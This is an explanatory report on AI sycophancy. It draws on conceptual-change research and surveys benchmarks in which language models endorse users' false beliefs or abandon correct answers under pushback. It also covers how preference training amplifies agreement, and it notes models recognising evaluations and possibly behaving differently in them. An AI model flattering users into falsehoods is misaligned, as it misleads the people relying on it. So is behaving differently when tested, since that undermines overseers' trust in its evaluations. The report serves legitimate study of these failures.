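# Correcting users' misconceptions without sycophancy: what research on conceptual change implies for AI assistants

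## Misconceptions, sycophancy and correction defined

In AI research, sycophancy is the tendency of an AI assistant to put agreeing with its user ahead of accuracy. If the user has a mistaken idea about how something works, a sycophantic assistant endorses it, or corrects it and then backs down when the user objects. For about four decades, psychologists and science educators have studied how people revise mistaken ideas, a process they call conceptual change. A person's beliefs reorganise so that a better idea replaces the mistaken one, or the mistaken one loses its influence. Much of this work concerns school science and predates chatbots, but it deals with a problem AI assistants also face, which is that telling people the truth often fails to change what they think.

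### One request, four replies

A teacher asks an assistant to help with a lesson on why summer is hot. The request is based on the idea that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. NASA's *What Causes the Seasons?* says this idea makes sense but is incorrect. NOAA's *Why Does Earth Have Seasons?* (2025), a page from the US weather and ocean agency, puts the distance at 91.4 million miles at the nearest point and 94.5 million at the farthest. But the Earth reaches the nearest point in January, in the northern winter. Sunlight is about 7 per cent stronger then than in July, which if anything makes the northern seasons milder. The tilt of the Earth's axis, about 23.4 degrees, causes the seasons. The hemisphere that leans towards the Sun gets steeper sunlight and longer days, and half a year later the other hemisphere does. If distance were the cause, north and south would have summer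 at the same time, as Science-Education-Research's *summer occurs when the Earth is nearest the Sun* points out.

Many well-educated people share the teacher's belief. In the late 1980s, filmmakers at a Harvard commencement asked alumni and faculty why the Earth has seasons. A majority had misconceptions about the seasons or the phases of the Moon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Seasons are caused by Earth's distance from the sun*. A University of Maryland physics slide about the film, *A Private Universe*, describes the same confusion among high school students and graduating Harvard seniors.

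The assistant can agree with the teacher that the Earth is closest to the sun in summer and write the lesson on that basis. It can offer a timetable, a quiz format and advice on colouring the diagram without mentioning the error. It can hedge by remarking, somewhere in a long and friendly reply, that the distance account is a bit of a simplification and that the class might enjoy hearing about the tilt as well. Or it can say that the distance explanation is common but false, point out that the Earth is closest to the sun in January, explain the tilt, and write a lesson that starts from the correct explanation.

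*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to factual errors, names the difference in wording between the last two replies. Explicit refutation says that the user's claim is false. Indirect pushback casts doubt on it through hedges or alternatives, as in the study's example "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". A careful reader could learn the truth from either reply, but the teacher, who wanted a lesson plan and had no question about astronomy, may not be reading that carefully.

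### What counts as a misconception

A misconception is a false belief that a person uses to explain or predict things. The teacher's belief explains why July is hot, and it leads to the false prediction that Australia also has its summer in July. *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It* (Chi, 2013) describes a similar case from biology. About half of the participants in Chi's studies thought that blood travels in a single loop, picking up oxygen in the heart, going out to the body and coming back. Their assumptions were wrong but consistent with each other, and a researcher who knew them could predict how a student would answer new questions.

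A slip, unlike a misconception, has no consistent pattern behind it. Someone who understands that Earth's tilt causes the seasons may still write in a hurry that summer comes when Earth is nearest the Sun, and will fix it on rereading. To screen out answers that students make up on the spot, researchers look for repetition. Chi's *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (2008) reports that 12 eighth-grade students showed 31 "stable" false beliefs about the circulatory system, meaning beliefs that appeared consistently on more than one occasion.

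Missing knowledge is also different from a misconception. A person who has never wondered why summer is hot has a gap that a sentence about the Earth's tilt can fill. The teacher already has an answer to that question. *Linking neuroscientific research on decision making to the educational context* similarly points out that people who think a battery and a single wire will light a bulb do have an idea about circuits, and that this idea helps explain why the same wrong answer keeps coming back.

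Calling a belief false also requires a standard that people can agree on. *On predictors of misconceptions about educational topics* defines misconceptions as beliefs that partly or completely contradict currently accepted research. This definition is easy to apply to beliefs about the Earth's orbit but harder to apply in fields such as education, where findings are often probabilistic and preliminary and people's values shape what they believe. A teacher who thinks eight-year-olds are too young for a lesson on the Earth's orbit has a contestable opinion, and an assistant would be overreaching if it called that opinion false.

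A person may also repeat misinformation they have only just read. Someone who read ten minutes ago that the Earth is nearest the Sun in July can repeat the claim without having used it to explain anything, and may drop it as easily as they picked it up. If they begin to reason from it, it becomes a misconception. This is a matter of degree, and it is seldom possible to tell from one message to a chatbot how far it has gone. The sentence in the teacher's request would look the same whether it came from a slip, a web page or twenty years of teaching the distance theory.

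The definition is harder to apply to simplifications. A teacher who draws the Earth's orbit as a circle draws something false. *Diagnostic of students' misconceptions using the Biological Concepts Instrument (BCI)* uses Cooper and Klymkowsky's term "didaskalogenic" for misconceptions that come from teaching itself, commonly through shortcuts such as the lock-and-key model in biology. Whether the circle counts as one depends on how pupils use it. It helps them with the seasons, because it leads them to expect, correctly, that the Earth's distance from the Sun has little effect. It would mislead them if they used it to work out whether the Sun looks the same size all year. An oval orbit is more accurate but can do more harm. Jenny Shipway, writing about lessons on the seasons, warns that diagrams often exaggerate the oval to show where the Sun sits, and that learners who already believe distance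 causes the seasons are very likely to take such a diagram as support.

For a teacher in Sydney, the sentence in the request is true as a statement about dates, because summer there does come when the Earth is nearest the Sun. It is still false as an explanation, and it gives the wrong answer for London. The definition includes "explain or predict" because checking the sentence alone against an almanac would miss the Sydney teacher's misconception.

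Some researchers prefer "alternative conceptions" or "intuitive conceptions" because "misconception" has carried negative associations about the learner. *Is there more than the sewage plant?*, a study of what university freshmen believe about the urban water cycle, keeps "misconception" for its clarity and applies it to statements without judging the people who make them, which seems sensible.

### Factual sycophancy and what resembles it

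Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy as a model endorsing a claim because the user appears to support it, when the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false. Applying this definition requires knowing how the model would answer without the user's influence, so a researcher has to ask the question twice, once neutrally ("What causes the seasons?") and once with the user's belief attached, and compare the answers.

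*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines this more formally. Let *c* be the user's claim, *y* the model's answer and *y*\* the truth. Genuine agreement is *y* = *c* = *y*\*. Sycophantic agreement is *y* = *c* while *c* ≠ *y*\*, as when a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model also answers 5. This formula alone would also count a model that agrees with a user's false claim because it has the same misconception, such as that distance from the sun causes the seasons. The paper therefore analyses only items that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. A model that lacks the right answer is mistaken rather than sycophantic, and it needs better knowledge. More facts will not cure sycophancy, because a sycophantic model can already give the right answer.

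It is less clear whether silence counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and class it as implicit sycophancy when a model continues the conversation without addressing the user's error. Only 11 of the papers cover that form, while 44 cover open agreement with a factual or logical error. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, who rated indirect ways of siding with a user's position about as sycophantic as open ones. This seems right for the lesson request, because an assistant that helps build a lesson on the distance theory has endorsed it in practice, even if it never says so. A reply that only suggested how long the quiz should last would be harder to call sycophantic.

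A reply can be polite without being sycophantic. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions, all necessary, for calling a reply sycophantic: the user gives a cue, such as a stated belief; the reply shifts towards that cue; and the shift damages epistemic integrity, which covers factual grounding, calibrated uncertainty and appropriate correction. Warmth alone does not meet these conditions. NASA's page, for example, warmly tells readers that their mistaken idea "makes sense" and corrects it in the same sentence. Hedging can meet all three conditions if it replaces a correction. This definition is wider than factual sycophancy, since it does not require a factual error. Praise is also a separate matter, since a reply can call the teacher brilliant and still explain the seasons correctly.

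Sycophancy is hardest to distinguish from warranted updating, in which a model revises its answer because someone has given it good reason. Many tests count how often a model changes its answer after the user responds. *BASIL* (2025) objects that the user's response may contain valid evidence, so changing the answer may be rational. Suppose the assistant has told the teacher that the Earth is farthest from the Sun in summer, and the teacher replies that the school is in Sydney. The assistant should revise that statement but still give the tilt as the cause of the seasons. If the teacher writes only "I'm fairly sure it's the distance", the assistant has almost no new evidence, and withdrawing the correct answer or making it vaguer would be capitulation. The experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues rated changing from a correct to an incorrect answer after the user pushes back as the most sycophantic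 of the behaviours they were shown.

Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true. Credible evidence can point the wrong way, and a bare assertion can happen to be right. Their ideal standard is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a belief by the strength of the new evidence. As an invented example, suppose a model puts the odds at 99 to 1 that the seasons are caused by the Earth's tilt and not its distance from the Sun, and people are twice as likely to insist on the distance theory if it is true as if it is false. When a teacher insists on the distance theory, the odds fall to 99 to 2, so the probability of the tilt explanation is still about 98 per cent. The multiplier is small because so many people insist on the distance theory even though it is false. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that nobody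 knows these quantities exactly in real conversations, so the rule is a guide to what would be reasonable, not a description of what models do.

How sycophancy is defined affects which models appear sycophantic. Ye and colleagues point to two tests that rank Google's Gemini at opposite extremes. Gemini is the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which measures how models respond to factual rebuttals, and the least on ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice. Both results can be correct because the tests measure different things.

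### Preference training

To build an assistant, developers first train a base model to continue text from a huge collection of documents. Preference training later adjusts the model towards replies that get higher ratings from people or from a model of their judgments.

The developer first takes a request such as the teacher's, has the model write two replies, and asks a person which is better. That person may be a paid rater with written guidelines or an ordinary user who clicks on one of the replies. The developer records which reply the person chose, but not necessarily why.

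People cannot judge every reply that a model writes during training, so the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts which reply people would prefer. The reward model takes a request and a reply and returns a score, *r*. A standard formula turns the scores of replies A and B into a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

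Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

In the next step, optimisation, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the same comparisons.

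A model's training target is the outcome that training scores and so pushes the model to produce. In preference training, the target is a reply that people like better than the alternative. If raters tended to pick the cheerful lesson plan with the distance diagram over the one that opens by contradicting the teacher, the reward model would learn to score the cheerful plan higher, whatever the raters' reasons. In a survey of experts by Ye and colleagues, 88.7 per cent agreed that preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. Raters also normally choose soon after reading the replies, so their choices contain no information about what the teacher will believe next month.

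### Three different successes

Even if the assistant gives the clear correction, the teacher may not notice or accept it, and a teacher who accepts it may have stopped believing it some weeks later. People use the word "correction" for the assistant's statement, the teacher's acceptance of it, and the lasting change in belief, so a claim that a model "corrects misconceptions" may refer to any of the three.

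Most research on sycophancy examines only what the model said, and Ye and colleagues observe that few studies directly measure what happens to the user's beliefs. *Pushback in a Haystack* is an exception. Its 300 participants rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Even when the reply contained an explicit refutation, which an evaluation of the text alone would count as a success, fewer than half of the English and German speakers' later ratings were at the "inaccurate" end of the scale.

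A person can also accept a correct statement without giving up the misconception. Chi describes how students with the single-loop picture can read that the heart pumps blood to the lungs and take it to mean that the blood delivers oxygen there, as it does everywhere else. They see no conflict, so they add the statement to their mistaken picture. A teacher may likewise learn to explain the seasons with the word "tilt" while thinking that the tilt matters because it brings one hemisphere nearer the Sun. Even the article in The Christian Science Monitor, which was written to correct the distance theory, places summer in the hemisphere that is "closer". Asking users whether they agree with the reply would not reveal this kind of misunderstanding, but asking them to explain or predict something new is more likely to.

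A lasting correction is a change towards the truth that is still present when someone tests the person later, without help. The ratings in *Pushback in a Haystack* cannot show whether a correction lasted, because participants gave them in the same sitting. A teacher might sincerely accept the tilt explanation in November but return to the distance theory by spring, after years of using it and with the old oval diagram still on the classroom wall. The conversation may even strengthen the false belief, which is called entrenchment. To find out what happened to the belief, someone would have to ask the teacher a few weeks later what season it is in Sydney in July, and why.

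## How models give way to false beliefs, and how often

A teacher planning a lesson on summer may believe that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons, and can lead an assistant to agree in three ways. The request may take the theory for granted, so the assistant has to notice a claim it wasn't asked about. The teacher may ask what causes the seasons and add "I think it's the distance from the Sun". Or the teacher may object after the assistant correctly explains the tilt of the Earth's axis. An assistant that correctly answers the bare question "What causes the seasons?" can still fail in all of these situations, so researchers have built separate tests for them.

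### False premises in a request

In a false-premise test, the researcher builds a falsehood into a request for something else and checks whether the model goes along with it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, gave five leading models illogical requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate to each other. The models had the information needed to spot the problem, yet compliance rates reached 100 per cent. Refusals rose when the researchers told the models they could refuse and prompted them to recall the relevant facts.

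Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) tested whether chatbots accept false statements about films and novels. According to Stuff (2026), a model first writes true and false statements about a film, then tries in a separate conversation to tell which are true. Finally, the researchers present the model with its own false statements, sometimes in a friendly remark such as "For me, I really love the scene where …", followed by a dinosaur or a time machine that isn't in the film. The second step separates factual sycophancy from ignorance. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes more than 40,000 questions about 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted and repeated falsehoods nearly half the time, ChatGPT and Grok resisted moderately well, and Claude resisted best.

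How often models give way depends heavily on which falsehoods the researchers choose. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (2026) covers eleven well-known vaccine myths. All the models consistently rejected them, even in prompts where the user was a convinced believer. Rebuttals of famous vaccine myths are easy to find online, but none exist for a film scene that a model has just made up. The distance theory is as well known as many vaccine myths, but the teacher assumes it instead of asking about it, which makes it more like the drug claims.

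### A belief stated with the question

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when a user states a belief, using 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese search queries. The researchers asked Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each question on its own, and then again with "I think the answer is Yes" or "I think the answer is No" added. They ran every version both with and without the models' step-by-step reasoning. The models could reply only Yes, No or Uncertain.

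When the user stated a wrong belief, 12.1 per cent of DeepSeek's correct answers without reasoning became wrong, and another 18.4 per cent became "Uncertain". A test that counted only wrong answers would have missed the larger loss. Reasoning made all three models less likely to switch from a correct answer to "Uncertain", but more likely to switch from "Uncertain" to the user's wrong answer, which happened to 56.1 per cent of Qwen's uncertain answers and 39.8 per cent of Doubao's.

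Those last two figures, the most striking in the study, are weak evidence of factual sycophancy. The models answered only 44 to 63 per cent of the questions correctly even when nobody stated a belief, so many of their uncertain answers were probably about things they did not know.

The changes from correct answers also need a comparison, so the study includes users whose belief is right. DeepSeek without reasoning fell from 51.5 per cent correct to 47.4 when the user was wrong, but it also fell to 48.1 when the user was right. Most of that drop seems to come from having a belief in the prompt, not from agreeing with it. Qwen with reasoning fell from 61.3 per cent correct to 56.1 when the user was wrong but rose to 71.0 when the user was right, so it was following the user. The two models lost similar amounts of accuracy when the user was wrong, 4.1 and 5.2 points, for what look like different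 reasons.

Liu and colleagues then told the models not to accommodate the user's view unless the facts supported it. This raised the accuracy of Qwen with reasoning from 56.1 to 63.3 per cent when the user was mistaken, but lowered it from 71.0 to 64.4 per cent when the user was well informed. With a mistaken user, Doubao without reasoning agreed with fewer falsehoods, but its uncertain answers rose from 36.3 to 50.0 per cent of the total and its correct answers fell from 42.1 to 37.8 per cent.

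### Pressure on a tutor

Testing for capitulation requires a longer exchange, because the model must have a chance to correct the user before the user objects. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces such a test for tutoring, called EDUFRAMETRAP. It has 360 misconceptions, 60 each from mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. One language model drafted them, and another checked that each was wrong at an introductory level and that a student could plausibly defend it with a more advanced idea.

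Each dialogue has four turns. The student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student presses for agreement, and the tutor replies again. Only the tutor's second reply counts towards the score. The student presses in one of these ways:

- **Context switch.** The student defends the mistake with technical language that is valid in some other context. A student with the distance theory might bring up perihelion, the point where the Earth is nearest the Sun, and the law by which light weakens with distance. Both are real, and neither explains a northern summer.
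- **Authority.** The student cites notes, a textbook or a teacher, as in "my notes say I'm right".
- **Face-saving.** The student asks for reassurance, as in "please don't tell me I'm wrong".

The student's confidence also varies between tentative, plain and assertive. Each misconception therefore yields nine dialogues, for a total of 3,240. Kasneci and Kasneci used 108 of the misconceptions to refine the scoring and took their results from the other 252. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave way almost equally often overall but under different pressures.

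| Pressure | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Context switch | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Face-saving | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All dialogues | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The two tutors' rates in the bottom row are similar, but GPT-5.2 gave way about twice as often as Claude to a student who wanted reassurance, and Claude gave way more than twice as often as GPT-5.2 to a student with impressive jargon. Rates also varied by subject, reaching 30.2 per cent for Claude on context switches in chemistry and 28.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 on face-saving in economics.

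The results do not show models agreeing more with assertive students than with hesitant ones. GPT-5.2 gave way to authority and face-saving pressure between 16 and 20 per cent of the time at every level of student confidence. Claude gave way most often when tentative students switched context, at 27.0 per cent, compared with 12.3 and 14.3 per cent when more confident students did so. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that the plausibility of the technical framing may matter more than how sure the student sounds.

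The test compares kinds of pressure better than it measures the effect of pressure itself. It has no dialogue in which the student simply asks again without applying pressure, so there is no baseline for the 14 per cent. The score also ignores the tutor's first reply, so the failures may include tutors that never corrected the student. Kasneci and Kasneci present the figures as early evidence about two models, not as an estimate for AI tutors in general.

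### Judging whether a tutor gave way

The test produced 4,529 usable replies. To identify those that gave way to a false belief, Kasneci and Kasneci first used the two models that had played the tutor, GPT-5.2 and Claude, as automatic judges. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, while Claude flagged 14.1 per cent of GPT-5.2's replies.

The GPT-5.2 judge seems to have allowed more reassurance and hedging in general before it stopped counting a reply as a correction. Self-favouring is probably not the main reason for its leniency towards its own model, because it was also lenient with Claude, flagging 5.3 per cent of Claude's replies when the final figure was 14.0 per cent. The Claude judge flagged 13.9 per cent of Claude's replies, close to the final figure.

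The judges disagreed about 530 replies. The researchers read all of them and decided that 520 had given way. They also read a random sample of replies on which the judges agreed, and overturned 10 of the 98 usable passes in it. Almost 3,900 replies passed both judges, and the researchers read only that sample of them. If about a tenth of all those passes were failures, the tutors gave way about 23 per cent of the time, not 14. Because the sample is small, it is consistent with an overall rate anywhere from about 19 to 29 per cent. The researchers had also designed the test, and independent readers might have judged some replies differently.

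A gentle correction can be hard to tell from giving way to a false belief because the two can share most of their words. Suppose a student believes that the Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons, and begs the tutor not to say that this is wrong. The tutor might reply that the student's reasoning makes a lot of sense, that distance does affect how much sunlight reaches the Earth, and that the Earth's tilt is another important factor. A judge looking for the correct explanation would find it in the mention of tilt, but a judge looking for a correction would notice that the reply never rejects the distance theory.

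### Objections that give no reason

Many users who object say only that the answer is wrong. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separates the act of objecting from the information a user supplies. The main experiment put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which got 119 right. When the user replied "I think that's wrong" and offered no alternative, the model changed 71 right answers to wrong ones and 12 wrong answers to right ones. Accuracy fell from about 60 per cent to 30.

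After the objection, the model lost 60 per cent of its right answers and corrected 15 per cent of its wrong ones. This suggests that the objection did not make the model check its work, since checking should correct errors more readily than it introduces them. Tran compares the effect to added randomness. Merely asking the model to answer again, without saying that it was wrong, turned five right answers into wrong ones and corrected no errors.

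Supplying an answer had a much stronger effect, whether the answer was right or wrong. The model corrected 57 of its 81 errors when the user just stated the correct answer, and abandoned 77 of its 119 correct answers when the user just stated a plausible wrong one. It abandoned only 30 when the user also explicitly challenged its answer, so a bare "it's the distance" might mislead this model more often than "you're wrong, it's the distance".

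A user who suspects an error but does not know the right answer therefore gains very little by objecting. Of the 81 answers that were still wrong after one repeat of the question, further repeats up to the fifth turn corrected two, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75 to 95 per cent, depending on the wording. Tran found the same contrast in other open models, most with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some were harder to mislead than others, and Phi-4's accuracy hardly changed when a user pressed a wrong answer on it. Tran labels most of these results exploratory, and they come from models much smaller than today's leading assistants.

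The weakness also appeared in a larger group of models. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) summarises a report on AI and climate information that UNESCO and University College London published in November 2026. The researchers challenged correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. All 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection. The report gives no results by model for this experiment, so Illingworth ran 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using disagreement, a claim of expertise and made-up evidence. Only ChatGPT gave way, after the user claimed to be a scientist. The trial is too small to rank the products, but its result fits Kasneci and Kasneci's finding that GPT-5.2 was weak against appeals to authority.

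### The same claim fifty times

Most of these tests end after one or two replies. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested much longer conversations in a study published in *Scientific Reports*. Hedrih (2026) describes the study in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*. The researchers wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation. They did this with seven models and collected 5,000 replies from each.

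The share of replies that affirmed the falsehood ranged from 0.08 per cent (four replies) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3 per cent for ChatGPT 3.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro was second highest at 3.1 per cent, and the other four were below 1.5 per cent. These numbers include some ordinary errors, because the researchers also counted replies that rejected the statement but introduced another significant falsehood.

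A single-question test would have understated how often ChatGPT 3.5 gives way. The model affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at the first message and 18 by the fiftieth. In some conversations it rejected a statement, later began to agree, and then switched back and forth, so the answer a user ended up with would have depended on when they stopped asking. The model affirmed obscure statements more often than familiar ones. Obscure statements made up 18 per cent of the prompts but 23.4 per cent of the affirmations.

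The researchers also showed the models their own false replies in a new conversation, without the earlier pressure. According to the University of Arizona's *Study* (2026), a news release, four of the models corrected every error. Those models evidently had the right information, so sycophancy explains their errors better than ignorance does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four errors, and it may have had those facts wrong.

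In a further experiment, the researchers sent the models a series of 33 increasingly hostile messages that ended in insults, and DeepSeek-R1 scored as the most persuadable. The University of Arizona attributes this mostly to the model's habit of answering sarcastically. The researchers could not reliably interpret the sarcasm, so some of what looked like agreement may have been mockery.

### What developers report about newer models

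All seven of those models are old by the standards of late 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also replaced the two that EDUFRAMETRAP tested. One source on newer models is the system card, in which a developer describes how it tested a model before release. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic calls sycophancy "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. It also describes Sonnet 5 as less well aligned overall than recent models in its more capable Opus and Mythos classes. A school can use a phrase such as "markedly improved" to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often the better one will endorse a pupil's mistake.

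Such claims depend on the test settings. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most use happens there, and capability tests at the highest. This is sensible, but the model may behave differently when a user turns reasoning up, as the Chinese models did.

Newer models are also more likely to notice that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic reported signs of this in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In these transcripts, the model's internal states represented the situation as a test, and this awareness affected a real choice. The article criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. A model that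 recognises a staged argument about the seasons might hold its position there but still give way to a real teacher.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

Set side by side, the results invite a ranking that they cannot support.

| Source | What the user does | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIT | Mentions false details of a film or novel | Falsehoods the model accepts | Nearly 50% (Gemini, DeepSeek) |
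| Liu and colleagues | States a wrong belief with the question | Correct answers that become wrong | 12.1% (DeepSeek, no reasoning) |
| Kasneci and Kasneci | Presses a tutor once | Second replies that give way | 14.2% (GPT-5.2), 14.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Tran | Says "I think that's wrong" once | Correct answers that become wrong | 60% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Hedrih | Repeats a falsehood 50 times | All replies that affirm it or add another falsehood | 0.08% to 12.3% (seven models) |

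The last column shows a lower rate for repeating a falsehood fifty times than for objecting once, but the difference may come from the models and questions used. Qwen2.5-7B was challenged on trivia answers in which it may have had little confidence, while most of the Arizona statements reversed widely known facts. The percentages also have different denominators. Tran's 60 per cent is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, and those same 71 answers make up 36 per cent of all 200.

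Other experiments also yield several rates from the same data. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed 3 per cent of the false statements at the first message and 18 per cent at the fiftieth, and averaged 12.3 per cent over the whole conversation. GPT-5.2 gave way in none of its tutoring dialogues according to one automatic judge and in 14.1 per cent according to the other. Because the choice of judge can change a rate that much within one experiment, a gap of ten points between two experiments is weak evidence about which model is more sycophantic.

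Liu and colleagues allowed only one-word replies, which are easy to score but leave no room for the partial concessions that the judges in EDUFRAMETRAP disagreed about. Real assistants write paragraphs, so the one-word test probably misses some of the ways they yield to false beliefs.

Comparisons between two models are more reliable when both face the same questions, pressure and judge. Even then, a low rate of giving way can mislead if the user in the test is always wrong. A model that rejected every correction, including valid ones, would get a perfect score on most of these tests.

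## Why training on human preferences favours agreement

The usual explanation of sycophancy consists of three claims. Raters who compare replies somewhat prefer the one that agrees with the user. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score agreement higher. Optimising the assistant against that score then makes agreement far more common than the raters' mild preference would suggest.

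The mathematics of the last step is sound. The evidence about raters is more mixed, and some open models are already sycophantic before preference training starts, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

### What raters choose

Much of the later literature relies on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and the paper estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

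That analysis mixes users who were right with users who were wrong. In a second experiment covering 266 misconceptions, crowdworkers without internet access compared a reply that endorsed the misconception with one that corrected it and gave an explanation. They usually chose the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The false replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each.

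Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the same pull towards agreement in three collections of human choices. In all three, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points of all comparisons in HH-RLHF (the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in each collection. Excluding ties, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in about 59 per cent of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52 per cent in Community Alignment.

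Much of this preference is harmless, since the margins were often largest where the user was right. When the user made a false claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, the margin varied widely between collections, from 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena to 3.4 in HH-RLHF and minus 2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena gathers votes from people on their own conversations, while Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The margin seems to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what they think they are rating.

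Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest one reason in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference training. A rater may favour an agreeable reply because it feels supportive, or because the rater shares the user's misconception. They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the request also rates the replies. For example, a teacher who believes the distance theory may choose the reply that confirms it, even without wanting flattery, because the correct reply seems wrong.

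Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter. They also point out that if agreement wins mostly because users are mostly right, a model may still learn the broader and potentially harmful lesson that agreement earns reward. They did not train any models on the three collections, so how often this happens is unknown.

### What reward models learn from the choices

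Sharma and colleagues also scored the 266 misconceptions with the reward model used to train Claude 2. It gave the sycophantic reply a higher score than a bare denial ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me") 95 per cent of the time. This comparison overstates the model's bias towards sycophancy, because the sycophantic reply offered an explanation and the denial did not. Truthful replies that explained the error usually scored higher than sycophantic ones, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

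Other reward models vary widely in how much a user's wrong suggestion affects their scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions that a reward model had scored correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The share on which the model then favoured the wrong answer ranged from 11.7 per cent for Skywork-Llama-8B on one set of factual questions to 86.9 per cent for DeBERTa on multiple-choice arithmetic. Larger models may be less susceptible. On the arithmetic questions, the share was 59.6 per cent for a Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters and 25.2 per cent for one with 8 billion.

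Developers also use language models as judges in place of people, and these models can favour agreement more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), humans and reward models both favoured sycophantic replies about 50 per cent of the time, while language models acting as judges favoured them 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

The instructions given to a judge can also favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model using 20 such rubrics and using 20 that rewarded the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent with the first group and 36.9 per cent with the second. The gap is modest,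 and the researchers had chosen the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce it. When values were chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a mild preference can grow. Suppose raters choose the reply that endorses the distance theory over the reply that corrects it 55 per cent of the time. The formula that turns reward scores into preferences, known as the Bradley-Terry model, can be run backwards to find the gap in reward between the two replies:

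Δ = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Optimisation weighs this gap against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let *p* be the starting model's probability of agreeing with the teacher, *q* the probability after training, and *w* the weight of the penalty. Training then looks for the *q* that maximises

qΔ − w [ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ]

The first term is the extra reward from agreeing. The expression in brackets, called the KL divergence, measures how far *q* has moved from *p*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

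q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × e^(Δ/w)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the multiplier is e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. If the starting model agrees 20 per cent of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.25. Training raises them to about 1.85, a probability of 65 per cent. The rate of agreement more than triples, even though raters prefer agreement only slightly more than half the time.

The result depends heavily on both the preference and the penalty, as these further invented cases show. Each starts from a model that agrees 20 per cent of the time.

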